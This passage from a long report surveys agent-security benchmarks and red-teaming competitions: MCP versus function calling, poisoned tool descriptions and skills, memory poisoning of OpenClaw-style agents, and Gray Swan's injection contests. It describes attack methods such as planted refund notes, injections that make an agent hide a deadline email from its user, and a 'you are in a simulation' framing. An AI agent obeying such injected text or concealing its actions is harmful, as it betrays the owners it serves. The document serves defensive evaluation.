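TAP's general attacks succeeded much more often when a stronger model wrote them. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the writer raised their ASR from 10.7% to 45.2% on Qwen3-4B and from 0.4% to 4.7% on GPT-5. Attackers now have better models than GPT-5, so the 4.7% probably understates the ASR they could achieve against GPT-5. However, the general attacks on GPT-5 never succeeded in Travel, the one workplace that the researchers had kept out of the search.

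*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) has results for newer closed models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro alternated as attacker and defender in 945 multi-turn contests. Attackers succeeded against Opus in 7.9% of its contests, against GPT-5.4 in 9.5% and against Gemini in 16.8%. The difference between Opus and GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance.

The models ranked very differently in individual scenarios. In a larger repeat of the scenario in which the agent must protect a secret, Opus lost 30 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 lost six and Gemini lost three. In a scenario where the attacker fabricates authority to get a paper accepted, Gemini lost 26 of 60, GPT-5.4 lost one and Opus lost none. A company choosing between these models would need to know which of the two failures would do it more harm.

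### Direct function calling and MCP

The software that connects a model to its tools might also affect security. In *Bridging AI and Software Security*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) compared two designs using 3,250 attack scenarios and seven models. In direct function calling, the agent's program sends the tool definitions to the model and runs the chosen tool itself. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the agent's program is a client that asks a separate server to run the tool. The overall attack success rate was 73.5% with function calling and 62.59% with MCP.

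| Target of the attack | Function calling | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| The model (prompt injection, for example) | 59% | 68.28% |
| The surrounding software (altered tool calls, for example) | 87.98% | 57% |
| Overall | 73.5% | 62.59% |

MCP did better only against attacks on the software. The overall rates are almost exactly the averages of the two categories, so they depend on the proportion of each kind of attack in the test. With the same rates in each category, MCP would have had the higher overall ASR if more than about 77% of the attacks had targeted the model. For a personal assistant that mostly faces hostile emails, the first row is more relevant than the third.

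Gasmi and colleagues used the same models, equivalent tools, the same attacks and the default settings, and ran each scenario three times. But some of their attacks on the software require the attacker to intercept the agent's traffic, which encryption normally prevents. With function calling, an attacker in that position could alter the list of tools directly, while with MCP the attacker usually had to compromise the server as well. Attacks on the software with function calling also succeeded more often on Microsoft's Azure (92.27%) than on Amazon's AWS (84.76%).

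The paper's results for simple attacks, which use one technique on one part of the system, are inconsistent. One passage gives 56% for function calling and 60% for MCP, and another gives 45.3% and 38.7%, which reverses the order. For chained attacks on Azure, the attack success rate rose from 35% for one-step chains to 95% for five-step chains. This is puzzling because each step is supposed to run only if the previous one succeeded, so a chain can't succeed more often than its first step. The longer chains may have started with more effective attacks, or the model judge that scored the runs may have counted partial success.

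A later benchmark allows a cleaner comparison. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents*, present RAS-Eval, which they have since updated with models from 2026. They ran identical tools, tasks and attacks through a bare MCP client and through AutoGen and LangChain, two frameworks in which developers normally register functions directly. These are the average ASRs over their eight models:

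| Location of the attack | AutoGen | LangChain | MCP client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output | 64% | 62% | 63% |
| Tool description | 69% | 70% | 68% |

The choice of protocol made almost no difference to attacks that work through text, as one would expect if the model receives the same descriptions and outputs either way.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

MCP can still increase the risk in practice, because it makes it easy to connect a server that a stranger wrote, and the server supplies its own tool descriptions. An attacker who controls the server can hide instructions in those descriptions. The benchmark MCPTox, which Sakib and colleagues cite, tests such attacks on real MCP servers. RAS-Eval has 200 attacks of this kind, but runs them on its own tools inside isolated containers. With the bare MCP client, their ASR ranged from 44.5% for Kimi K2.6 to 93.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

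These rates are high partly because of how Fu and colleagues built the attacks. A separate agent had up to 18 tries at each attack, first revising the wording and then switching to another goal if the model kept refusing. They ran this process against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-31B-it and GPT-OSS-20B and kept the best version of each attack. The 93.5% ASR is therefore for attacks selected partly because they worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The same model followed 90% of RAS-Eval's attacks in tool outputs, whereas Ma and colleagues found that it followed fewer than 10% of AgentDojo's static ones. The tests also assume that the user has already installed the hostile tool. Only scans of published tools can show how often that is likely to happen.

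RAS-Eval also shows the gap that Sakib and colleagues found between attacks in tool outputs and attacks in tool descriptions. With the MCP client, GLM-5.2 followed 12.5% of attacks in outputs and 47.5% of those in descriptions, while Kimi K2.6 followed 69.5% of attacks in outputs and 44.5% of those in descriptions.

RAS-Eval also covers malicious code hidden in a skill or tool. Fu and colleagues tested several defences against all four types of attack, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the coding harness OpenCode. The last column gives the average share of each task's requirements that the agent met under attack.

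| Defence | ASR, tool output | ASR, tool description | ASR, skill code | ASR, tool code | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 100% | 87.4% |
| Rules that block risky calls | 80.0% | 92.5% | 54.0% | 100% | 78.9% |
| Warnings about suspicious text | 29.5% | 61.0% | 89.5% | 99.5% | 77.8% |
| Inspection and repair of code before the task | 90.5% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 87.2% |

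The warnings work only on text the model can see, and the inspection works only on code. The researchers tested each defence separately, so we don't know how well they would work together. Inspection also requires access to the code, which users usually don't have when a tool runs on someone else's MCP server.

### Checking every step of a run

A check of the final state can miss damage that the attacker cleans up. In one of CAISI's tests, the attacker's goal included deleting the email that carried the stolen files, so a check that only searched the final mailbox for that email would have found nothing. Fu and colleagues describe a script that creates a forbidden folder, which a later step removes before the task ends.

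RAS-Eval deals with this by recording an execution trace, which has two parts:

T = (e₁, …, e_N) and Σ = (σ₀, …, σₘ)

Each event e is a tool call or the result that a tool returned. The state σ₀ describes the environment at the start, and σⱼ describes it after the j-th completed call. Recording the state of a whole computer after every call would take too many resources, so the software records only the facts that the evaluator's rules use.

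The evaluator writes these rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. F p means that p is true now or at some later point, G p that p is true now and at every later point, and O p that p is true now or was true at some earlier point. In the folder example, the attack succeeds if

F (the forbidden folder exists)

If the folder appears after the third call and is gone after the fifth, this formula is true of the run as a whole, although the folder no longer exists at the end. LTL can also express the order of events. A rule for the assistant on the laptop might be

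G (the agent sends an email → O (the owner approved it))

An existing program called a model checker then determines whether the trace satisfies each formula. It gives the same answer every time.

To measure how much the extra observation adds, Fu and colleagues scored the undefended agent's runs in three ways, changing only the evidence available to the checker.

| Location of the attack | Every step | Final state and tool calls | Tool calls only |
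|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output | 90.0% | 89.5% | 90.0% |
| Tool description | 90.5% | 89.5% | 91.0% |
| Skill code | 94.5% | 20.0% | 7.0% |
| Tool code | 100% | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| All | 93.8% | 73.9% | 47.0% |

For the two kinds of text attack, the simpler methods gave nearly the same ASR, because the model itself has to request the harmful action and the request appears in the record. Using only the final state changed 17 of the 200 verdicts on tool-output attacks, but these errors nearly cancelled out in the total. For hidden code, an evaluator who read only the tool calls would have missed almost every successful attack, since the record shows that the agent ran a tool but not what the tool did.

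Model judges had similar problems. On another set of runs by Gemma-4-31B-it, the LTL rules gave an ASR of 84.1%, a model judge gave 70.1%, and a judge that could explore the final environment with tools gave 49.0%. Fu and colleagues then altered the written record but not the agent's actions, for example by adding a claim that the agent had behaved securely. At least one of four such changes reversed the model judge's security verdict in 25.4% of runs and the exploring judge's in 40.9%. The LTL verdicts never changed, because the rules don't depend on what the agent says about its behavior.

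A rule can still be wrong, and the error then repeats in every run. An agent wrote the 956 rules for judging whether the user's task was complete, and people who checked a sample revised 128 of them, mostly because the rules were too strict. The security rules describe the harm that each attack was designed to cause, so if an agent leaked a file that no rule mentioned, RAS-Eval would count the run as secure.

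## Tests of complete agents that run commands

An agent in AgentDojo can move money or send email only inside the benchmark's simulation. To learn what an agent does with a real shell, researchers install the whole product on a machine, give it disposable files and accounts, and let it run commands. These tests include the harness's permission checks, the memory and the installed skills as well as the backbone model. The results are harder to interpret because a single rate reflects all of these components.

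### Six products and 205 instructions

In April 2026, Wang, Gao and colleagues published a test of this kind on OpenClaw and five products derived from it. They gave each product the same 205 instructions, in 13 categories based on MITRE ATT&CK, and tested OpenClaw twice, with different backbone models. The table shows how many instructions in each category they counted as successful attacks.

| Category | Cases | OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 mini | OpenClaw, Kimi-K2.5 | KimiClaw | ArkClaw | QClaw | AutoClaw | MaxClaw |
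|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (learning about the system and network) | 14 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 7 | 14 | 13 | 7 |
| Resource development (fetching attack tools) | 14 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Initial access (opening a way in) | 11 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Execution (running hostile code) | 12 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Persistence (keeping access after a restart) | 20 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
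| Privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) | 10 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Defence evasion (hiding activity) | 28 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 5 |
| Credential access (reading passwords and keys) | 14 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| Discovery (listing files, accounts and services) | 29 | 16 | 14 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 22 | 14 |
| Lateral movement (reaching other machines) | 12 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
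| Collection (gathering sensitive files) | 11 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Exfiltration (sending data out) | 15 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Impact (deleting data, disrupting services) | 15 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| All | 205 | 40 | 50 | 84 | 61 | 113 | 102 | 33 |
| Overall ASR | | 19.5% | 24.4% | 41.0% | 29.8% | 55.1% | 49.8% | 16.1% |

The overall attack success rate (ASR) ranges from 16.1% for MaxClaw to 55.1% for QClaw. The paper's summary table has slightly lower figures, such as 54.85% for QClaw, which match dividing by 206 cases instead of 205. Every product was weak on reconnaissance and discovery, where 48% to 100% of the instructions succeeded. The products differed much more in the other categories. For example, QClaw sent data out in 12 of the 15 exfiltration cases, and no other product did so in more than three.

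The paper reports a little over 1,200 interactions, or about one run for each product and case. Small gaps could therefore easily be chance, including the seven-case gap between MaxClaw and OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini. The gap between QClaw and MaxClaw is far too large to be chance, but the results don't show whether it comes from QClaw's harness or its backbone model.

Only the two OpenClaw columns isolate the effect of the model. Attacks succeeded 40 times with GPT-5.4 mini and 50 times with Kimi-K2.5, but each case was run only once, so the difference could be due to chance. With both models, attacks succeeded on 26 of the 43 reconnaissance and discovery instructions, so the whole difference came from the other categories, where the counts were 14 and 24. For an owner, the overall rates would matter less than the seven cases in which OpenClaw with Kimi-K2.5 handed over credentials (four)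 or sent data out (three). Neither happened with GPT-5.4 mini.

### Diagnostic commands as attacks

Many of the successes in the table are things that a system administrator does every day, such as displaying a computer's network settings or listing its running services. One of the paper's typical examples of a successful execution attack on AutoClaw prints four short test strings in a row, and its example of a successful impact attack lists the contents of a directory.

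Wang, Gao and colleagues count such commands because they also help an intruder learn about a system before attacking it. They argue that agents mistake the early steps of an attack for ordinary troubleshooting. This is a fair concern if a stranger's email prompts the command, but the instructions in this test were requests to the agent, and an owner who asks for the network settings should get them. Under Siu and colleagues' proposed definition, the action would be secure if it served an authenticated user's permitted objective.

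The paper also describes early failures as leading to later ones, from reconnaissance to stolen data. The category results can't establish this, because they count successes on separate instructions and don't show whether success at reconnaissance made exfiltration possible.

Without reconnaissance and discovery, 162 cases remain, and the ASR falls to 7.4% for MaxClaw, 8.6% for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini, 19.8% for ArkClaw, 30.9% for KimiClaw, 41.4% for AutoClaw and 46.3% for QClaw. The products stay in the same order, so the diagnostic commands don't explain the ranking. But they make the totals look more alarming, since they account for 26 of OpenClaw's 40 successes and 21 of MaxClaw's 33. Some of the remaining cases aren't clear-cut either, as the printed test strings show.

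A larger gap is that the study has no ordinary tasks. MaxClaw may have refused most of the instructions because it recognised them as dangerous, or because it refuses or fails at a lot of system administration. Someone choosing a product would need to know which. It would help to test each command in a matched pair of cases, one where it serves a legitimate purpose and one where it serves an attacker's. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026) uses a related design for OpenClaw. Each of its 42 cases combines an ordinary request with a compromised file, skill or memory entry, and the evaluators score the attack and the user's task separately.

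### The stage rates, recomputed

Wang, Gao and colleagues calculate their seven stage rates by regrouping the category counts, often counting one case under several stages, rather than by observing where each attack stopped. Readers can therefore check the rates against the table above. Of the 49 rates (seven stages for each of seven configurations), 46 agree with the paper's category tables and three don't.

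| Product and stage | As published | Recomputed from the categories |
|---|---|---|
| QClaw, tool execution | 17 of 84 (20.2%) | 47 of 84 (56.0%) |
| AutoClaw, tool execution | 13 of 55 (23.64%) | 35 of 84 (41.7%) |
| AutoClaw, state update | 13 of 45 (28.9%) | 35 of 74 (47.3%) |

Both AutoClaw rates leave out the 29 discovery cases, although the paper lists discovery under both stages. QClaw's published figure is identical to MaxClaw's, which suggests a copying error.

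These errors affect the paper's conclusions. It describes tool execution as the only stage where QClaw has relatively effective protection, and as AutoClaw's strongest stage, where call checks and sandboxing form a hard barrier. In the corrected figures, more than half of the tool-execution attacks on QClaw succeeded, and AutoClaw's lowest attack success rate is for result return (31.8%), not tool execution.

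Even the correctly calculated rates can mislead. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini has a state-update rate of 24.3%. The paper infers from this that an attacker could maintain a long-term presence. But 16 of the 18 successes counted in this rate are discovery cases, and listing a machine's services doesn't change anything the agent stores. In the persistence category, which tests long-term presence, one attack in 20 succeeded. A developer who used the stage table to decide what to fix might rebuild OpenClaw's memory even though the evidence mostly concerns diagnostic commands.

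### Poisoning what the agent keeps

A proper test of persistent state has to change what the agent stores and then check what the agent does later. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, February 2026) carried out the first step. It ran OpenClaw with three models that were already old (Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini), had an attacker tell the agent to alter a marker in its memory, and then looked for the new marker in OpenClaw's files.

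| Attack on memory | No defence | Strongest defence tested |
|---|---|---|
| Altering short-term memory | 46.1–57.3% | 13.0–16.2% |
| Altering long-term memory | 60.4–71.5% | 17.3–20.4% |
| Extracting from short-term memory | 33.5–41.0% | 11.6–15.4% |
| Extracting from long-term memory | 54.0–62.5% | 15.2–18.6% |

Each range covers the three models. The defence was extra instructions in the prompt. Checking the files gives good evidence of whether the agent changed its memory. But an altered marker is harmless until the agent acts on it, and these tests end once the marker is written, so they don't measure that later step.

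The same paper tests indirect injection with 131 high-risk skills from OpenClaw's public registry. The agent first carried out an unrelated step, whose result contained the injection, and the attack succeeded if the agent then called the attacker's chosen skill. The strongest of five attack styles had an ASR of 52.7% to 66.8%, depending on the model. Surrounding the prompt with protective text reduced this to between 17.1% and 22.0%. The paper also reports a response rate of 94% to 99%, but it counts a call to any skill as a response, including the attacker's, so this rate is weak evidence that the agent could still do the user's task with the defences in place.

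Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested the consequences of poisoning an agent. They connected one OpenClaw installation on a Mac Mini to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the local file system, using their own accounts and Stripe's test mode. Six of their 12 scenarios involve leaking private data, such as medical notes or a passport scan, and the other six involve actions that are hard to undo, such as refunding customers or deleting email.

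The researchers divided OpenClaw's persistent state into knowledge (the memory file), identity (the agent's persona, its rules and the owner's profile) and capability (its skills). They tested each model on 12 cases without poisoning and 76 with one kind of state poisoned, and ran the whole set five times. They confirmed the results from outside the agent, for instance by checking that an email had arrived.

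| Backbone model | ASR, nothing poisoned | Capability poisoned | Identity poisoned | Knowledge poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 71.5% | 75.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 57.7% | 63.1% | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 55.4% | 33.1% | 44.2% |
| Average | 24.6% | 68.3% | 64.3% | 74.4% |

In one case, the researchers planted a false note that the owner regularly issues a batch of refunds. When the agent later received a request for the usual refunds, it issued them without checking, whereas it had asked for confirmation when there was no note.

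Poisoning clearly makes these agents more dangerous, but how much depends on how success is defined. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without confirmation, so any pause counted as a defence, even a request for missing information. In one case, the agent uploads login details to "my backup location", whose address the attacker has planted in the owner's profile. An unpoisoned agent doesn't have that address, so it may have to ask for one however careless it is. Some of the rise from 24.6% may therefore come from the poison supplying a missing detail rather than making the agent less cautious.

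The study also measured the two phases separately, and multiplying their success rates overstated the success of the complete attack. For identity files, Opus 4.6 accepted 65.4% of the malicious changes. When the researchers planted the changes themselves, it carried out the harmful action in 60.8% of cases. The product is 39.8%, but the measured end-to-end ASR was 33.1%. For GPT-5.4, the product is 73.3% and the measured rate was 63.1%. Perhaps an agent weakens a malicious change by rewording it when writing it into its own files, or perhaps the changes it accepts are the ones it is less likely to act on later.

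### Skills with hidden code

The capability column in the table combines two very different attacks. Some malicious skills had harmful instructions in their written description, and others had harmful code in a script.

| Backbone model | ASR, instructions in the description | ASR, code in a script |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 77.1% |
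| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3% | 100% |

Opus 4.6 almost never obeyed a malicious description, but it ran every malicious script. GPT-5.4 sometimes read a script first and refused to run it. The two models have almost the same average for capability poisoning, 55.4% and 57.7%, so a developer couldn't tell from the averages that they need different protections. All of these rates are for skills that the owner has already installed.

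A more careful model can't help with code it doesn't read, so the owner has to rely on isolation. The isolation now needs testing too, because *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview saturates the paper's public sandbox benchmark.

Wang, Tu and colleagues tried several defences on Sonnet 4.5. The best was a security skill with a checklist for the agent to follow before any consequential action. It reduced the ASR to 17.5% for poisoned knowledge and 9.2% for poisoned identity, but only to 63.8% for poisoned capability. The skill had to be loaded at the start of each session. When the researchers only installed it, the agent didn't load it unprompted, and the three rates stayed between 71.7% and 83.1%. The checklist tells the agent to confirm more often, and the test counts every request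 for confirmation in the defence's favour, so these figures don't show how much the skill would slow down legitimate work.

The paper does report how another defence affected legitimate changes. This defence instructs the agent to show the owner any lasting change to the memory or identity files and wait for approval. Averaged over the four models, the share of malicious changes that went through fell from 87% to 5%. The share of legitimate changes that went through fell from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. The paper's conclusion that the protection effectively stops the agent from learning seems too strong, because the agent was following an instruction to ask first, and an owner who replied "yes" would presumably get the update. The actual drawbacks are an extra message for each change and the risk that the owner starts approving everything.

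### Poison that outlasts its source

A two-session test can show that poisoned memory works, but not how long it lasts. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) uses 155 longer sequences, most of them built from AgentDojo's tasks, with up to 60 task sessions sharing one memory. The attacker's text appears only once, in a tool result. The paper compares five memory systems that developers can attach to an agent, but the tools are simulated, so it does not test real commands.

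The benchmark has two measures of later harm. Behavioural reach is the share of sequences in which the agent does what the attacker wants at least once after the session with the injection. Task-level reach is the share of all later sessions in which it does so. If an agent misbehaves in one of ten later sessions, that sequence counts fully towards behavioural reach but only one-tenth towards task-level reach. Behavioural reach is more relevant when a single incident does the harm, such as leaking a password, and task-level reach when the harm accumulates, such as copying every invoice.

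All five memory systems let some attacks through, and tailoring the attack to the memory system raised success by about 2% to 31%. Yang and colleagues distinguish poison that stays in its original entry from poison that spreads. An agent that acts on a poisoned note may store a record of what it did, and that record can carry the instruction into later sessions. Deleting the original note would then not remove the instruction. *MemHarmBench* (2026) examines whether such a compromise can stay hidden while the agent otherwise behaves normally.

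### Attacks from outside, with a task to complete

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, the messages that poisoned the memory and identity files reached the agent through Telegram, the channel its owner uses. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) objects to such designs because a user's request to edit a configuration file is hard to regard as harmful, so an agent has little reason to refuse it. In its tests, attackers can only place text in the agent's environment, such as emails, web pages and files, while the user makes an ordinary request.

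RedClaw-Bench has 330 test cases. In 150 of them, the attacker tries to get malicious content into the agent's persistent state. In another 150, the content is already there and the attacker needs the agent to act on it. The other 30 are injections that take effect in the same session. RedClaw-Bench excludes any case whose success condition was true before the run started. Otherwise, an attack that aims to delete a file would count as successful if the file had never existed.

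The GPT-5.4 results show how much the harness matters when the model stays the same. The utility figures are from runs with the attack present.

| Harness | Planting: utility | Planting: ASR | Acting on it: utility | Acting on it: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 76.0% | 64.7% | 52.7% | 44.7% |
| Nanobot | 78.7% | 52.7% | 64.7% | 51.3% |
| NemoClaw | 68.7% | 37.3% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| ZeroClaw | 57.3% | 11.3% | 40.0% | 21.3% |
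| SeClaw | 39.3% | 9.3% | 37.3% | 6.7% |
| Codex | 61.7% | 65.0% | 81.7% | 65.0% |

NemoClaw, ZeroClaw and SeClaw are built with security as a priority. SeClaw has the lowest ASR in both columns but completed fewer than 40% of the tasks. The 205-case study could not detect this kind of trade-off. The trade-off isn't inevitable. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, ZeroClaw's ASR for planting was 18.7%, compared with 62.0% for OpenClaw, and their utility was nearly the same (75.3% against 76.0%). Once the malicious content was in place, however, ZeroClaw completed 64.0% of tasks with that model, compared with OpenClaw's 81.3%.

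The Codex row is less certain than the others. Its percentages don't match whole numbers of cases out of 150 but do match whole numbers out of 60, so the researchers probably tested Codex on a smaller set.

The high rates also reflect how Li and colleagues chose the cases. They kept an attack only if it had worked in a trial run, by default against OpenClaw running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Of the first 1,500 cases they generated, only 20.1% of the planting attacks and 46.1% of the others passed. An ASR of 64.7% on the attacks they kept is a good measure of whether attacks transfer between agents, but it greatly overstates the chance that a newly written attack will work.

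Selection probably also contributes to the contrast with older benchmarks. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5 had an attack success rate of at most 1% on AgentDojo. A model that resists AgentDojo's fixed attacks can still fail when an attack targets a configuration file or a skill.

Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*. They ran 406 tasks on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw with five models and planted unique fake credentials, called canaries, in each workspace. Software then searched for the canaries in nine output channels, including replies, outgoing messages, memory and logs. This detects a leak without anyone having to decide whether a command looks malicious, which avoids the problem with diagnostic commands.

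The overall ASR ranged from 20.2% to 69.7%, and hardening helped some models far more than others. Moving from OpenClaw to SeClaw cut the ASR from 69.7% to 21.9% for GPT-5.4 but only from 21.9% to 20.9% for Opus 4.6. In the 60 tasks on persistent state, the ASR for Opus was higher on SeClaw (31.7%) than on OpenClaw (10.0%). Malicious plugins run inside the harness without passing through the model. They succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw but never on SeClaw, which blocks them by not loading any plugins bundled with skills, so its users lose that feature.

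The two benchmarks give very different results for Gemini 3.1 Pro on SeClaw. Attacks on persistent state succeeded 61.7% of the time in Niu and colleagues' tests, while Li and colleagues measured 16.7% for planting malicious content and 13.3% for acting on it. The attacks differ, and the software versions may too. Niu and colleagues include changes to the harness's configuration and direct writes to memory by a skill, neither of which requires fooling the model with a document.

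## Red-teaming competitions and developers' own tests

Researchers or their software wrote most of the attacks described so far. In a red-teaming competition, outsiders attack the agents for prize money. They read each response, change the attack and try again. CAISI argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such competitions better test how a defence will hold up against real adversaries, particularly for models that already resist the known static attacks. (The game behind b3 also collected attacks from the public, but its researchers then turned 210 of them into a fixed test.) The organisers give up some control, because participants decide which models and scenarios to attack and how often.

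### The 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge

The security company Gray Swan ran the first large red-teaming competition for agents in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times and caused more than 62,000 policy violations. The 44 scenarios gave each agent simulated tools and rules to follow, such as not showing one patient's medical records to another. Every model broke its rules at least once in every scenario.

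The average attack success rate (ASR) was 12.7%, although the 62,000 successes were only 3.4% of the 1.8 million attempts. The paper divides successes by user sessions, which can contain several attempts, and this probably explains most of the difference. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect injections in 27.1%. For prohibited actions, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Unlike Sakib and colleagues in their two-surface experiment, the players didn't use identical text for direct and indirect attacks, so part of the gap may come from what they were trying to achieve with each.

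An automated judge scored the attempts first, and experts from the British and American government institutes could review appeals. Players had good reason to appeal only when the judge rejected an attack, so the human review would have corrected wrongly rejected attacks more often than wrongly accepted ones. Zou and colleagues later used a stricter model judge to select 4,700 attacks for a benchmark called ART.

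They ran ART on 19 models and measured the share of scenarios in which at least one attack made the agent break its rules. After one query this was between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and after ten it was close to 100% for most models. All the attacks had already worked on some model, so the result is closer to what someone with a collection of proven attacks could do. A newcomer would need many more tries. Some of the attacks needed very little adaptation. One template, with only the harmful request swapped, worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

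### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

Gray Swan's second competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, dropped direct attacks and counted an attack as successful only if the agent did what the attacker wanted and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that users mostly read the final reply because the full record of tool calls is too long to check. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. An injection in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal summary and misses the deadline.

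Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 were for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The published rates exclude a trial round that used four of the scenarios. At least one attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 remaining scenarios, and against Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

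Two judges scored the attacks. The tool judge was code that compared the agent's actions with the target action. The prompt judge was a language model that scored the visible response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment. To pass, an attack had to score above 7 on every criterion. Gray Swan chose that threshold from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on this data. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, two used only the prompt judge and seven used only the tool judge. In those seven, an attack could apparently count as a success even if the agent told the user about it.

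The concealment rule lowers the ASR, more for some models than for others. Dziemian and colleagues report what share of the runs that passed the tool judge also passed the prompt judge. Dividing each model's ASR by that share gives a rough estimate of how often the agent carried out the harmful action, whether or not it concealed it.

| Model | ASR | Share of harmful actions that also passed the prompt judge | Harmful action, hidden or not (estimate) |
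|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 53% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | 2.1% |

Haiku is 2.6 times as vulnerable as Opus when measured by attack success rate, but only about 1.5 times as vulnerable when measured by harmful actions. The rest of the difference comes from Opus more often revealing the attack in its reply. That helps when the user can undo the action, such as marking an email as read, but it doesn't help much if the agent has already sent a password to a stranger.

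Agents that call tools had the highest ASR, at 4.8%, followed by screen-operating agents at 3.1% and coding agents at 2.5%. Some models were easier to attack when operating a screen than when calling tools, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% against 8.9%) and Opus 4.5 (1.1% against 0.6%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they came from real coding sessions, which may be more like the models' safety training data. If so, the less realistic scenarios exaggerate the risk in the other two settings.

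### Attacks that work on other models

After the competition, Gray Swan ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues interpret this as evidence that attacks on robust models exploit a deeper weakness in how models follow instructions. Players could also have developed an attack on an easier model before trying it on Opus, in which case we would expect it to work on other models too. Either way, an evaluator who can use only a few hundred attacks should collect them from the most robust models available.

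Gray Swan released the test environment but only 95 of the attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and on none of the closed models. A developer who runs those 95 on a closed model should expect an attack success rate near zero, even if the model is vulnerable to other attacks. Gray Swan gives each participating company the attacks on that company's models, gives the British and American institutes the full set, and offers to run tests with the full set on request. Companies may use the data to make their models more robust, so a better score on a later Gray Swan test could partly reflect training on similar attacks.

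One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. In each, the participant told the agent that it was inside a simulation and presented the attack text as the simulation's controls.

An attack's success also depended partly on chance. When Gray Swan repeated successful attacks on the same model, many failed, although those on the Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time. The competition scored each attempt once, so it must also have counted as failures some attacks that would have worked on a second try.

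### Why 0.5% is not a ceiling

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. Players saw the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew the exact tool call they had to trigger. A real attacker would usually have to guess which tools an agent has and what its user has asked for. Gray Swan also asked companies to switch off any filters that normally screen the model's input and output.

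The 0.5% is an upper bound only in that the attacker had unusually good information. The average includes every failed attempt by a beginner, and each attack had one turn to work. In most scenarios, the competition also counted only hidden attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, in which the same model failed 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. An owner worried about a skilled attacker should plan around those figures rather than the 0.5%.

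Independent attempts would have raised the last two figures to 38% and 99%, so Opus 4.5 must have resisted some attacks or scenarios consistently.

### Uneven effort and the ranking

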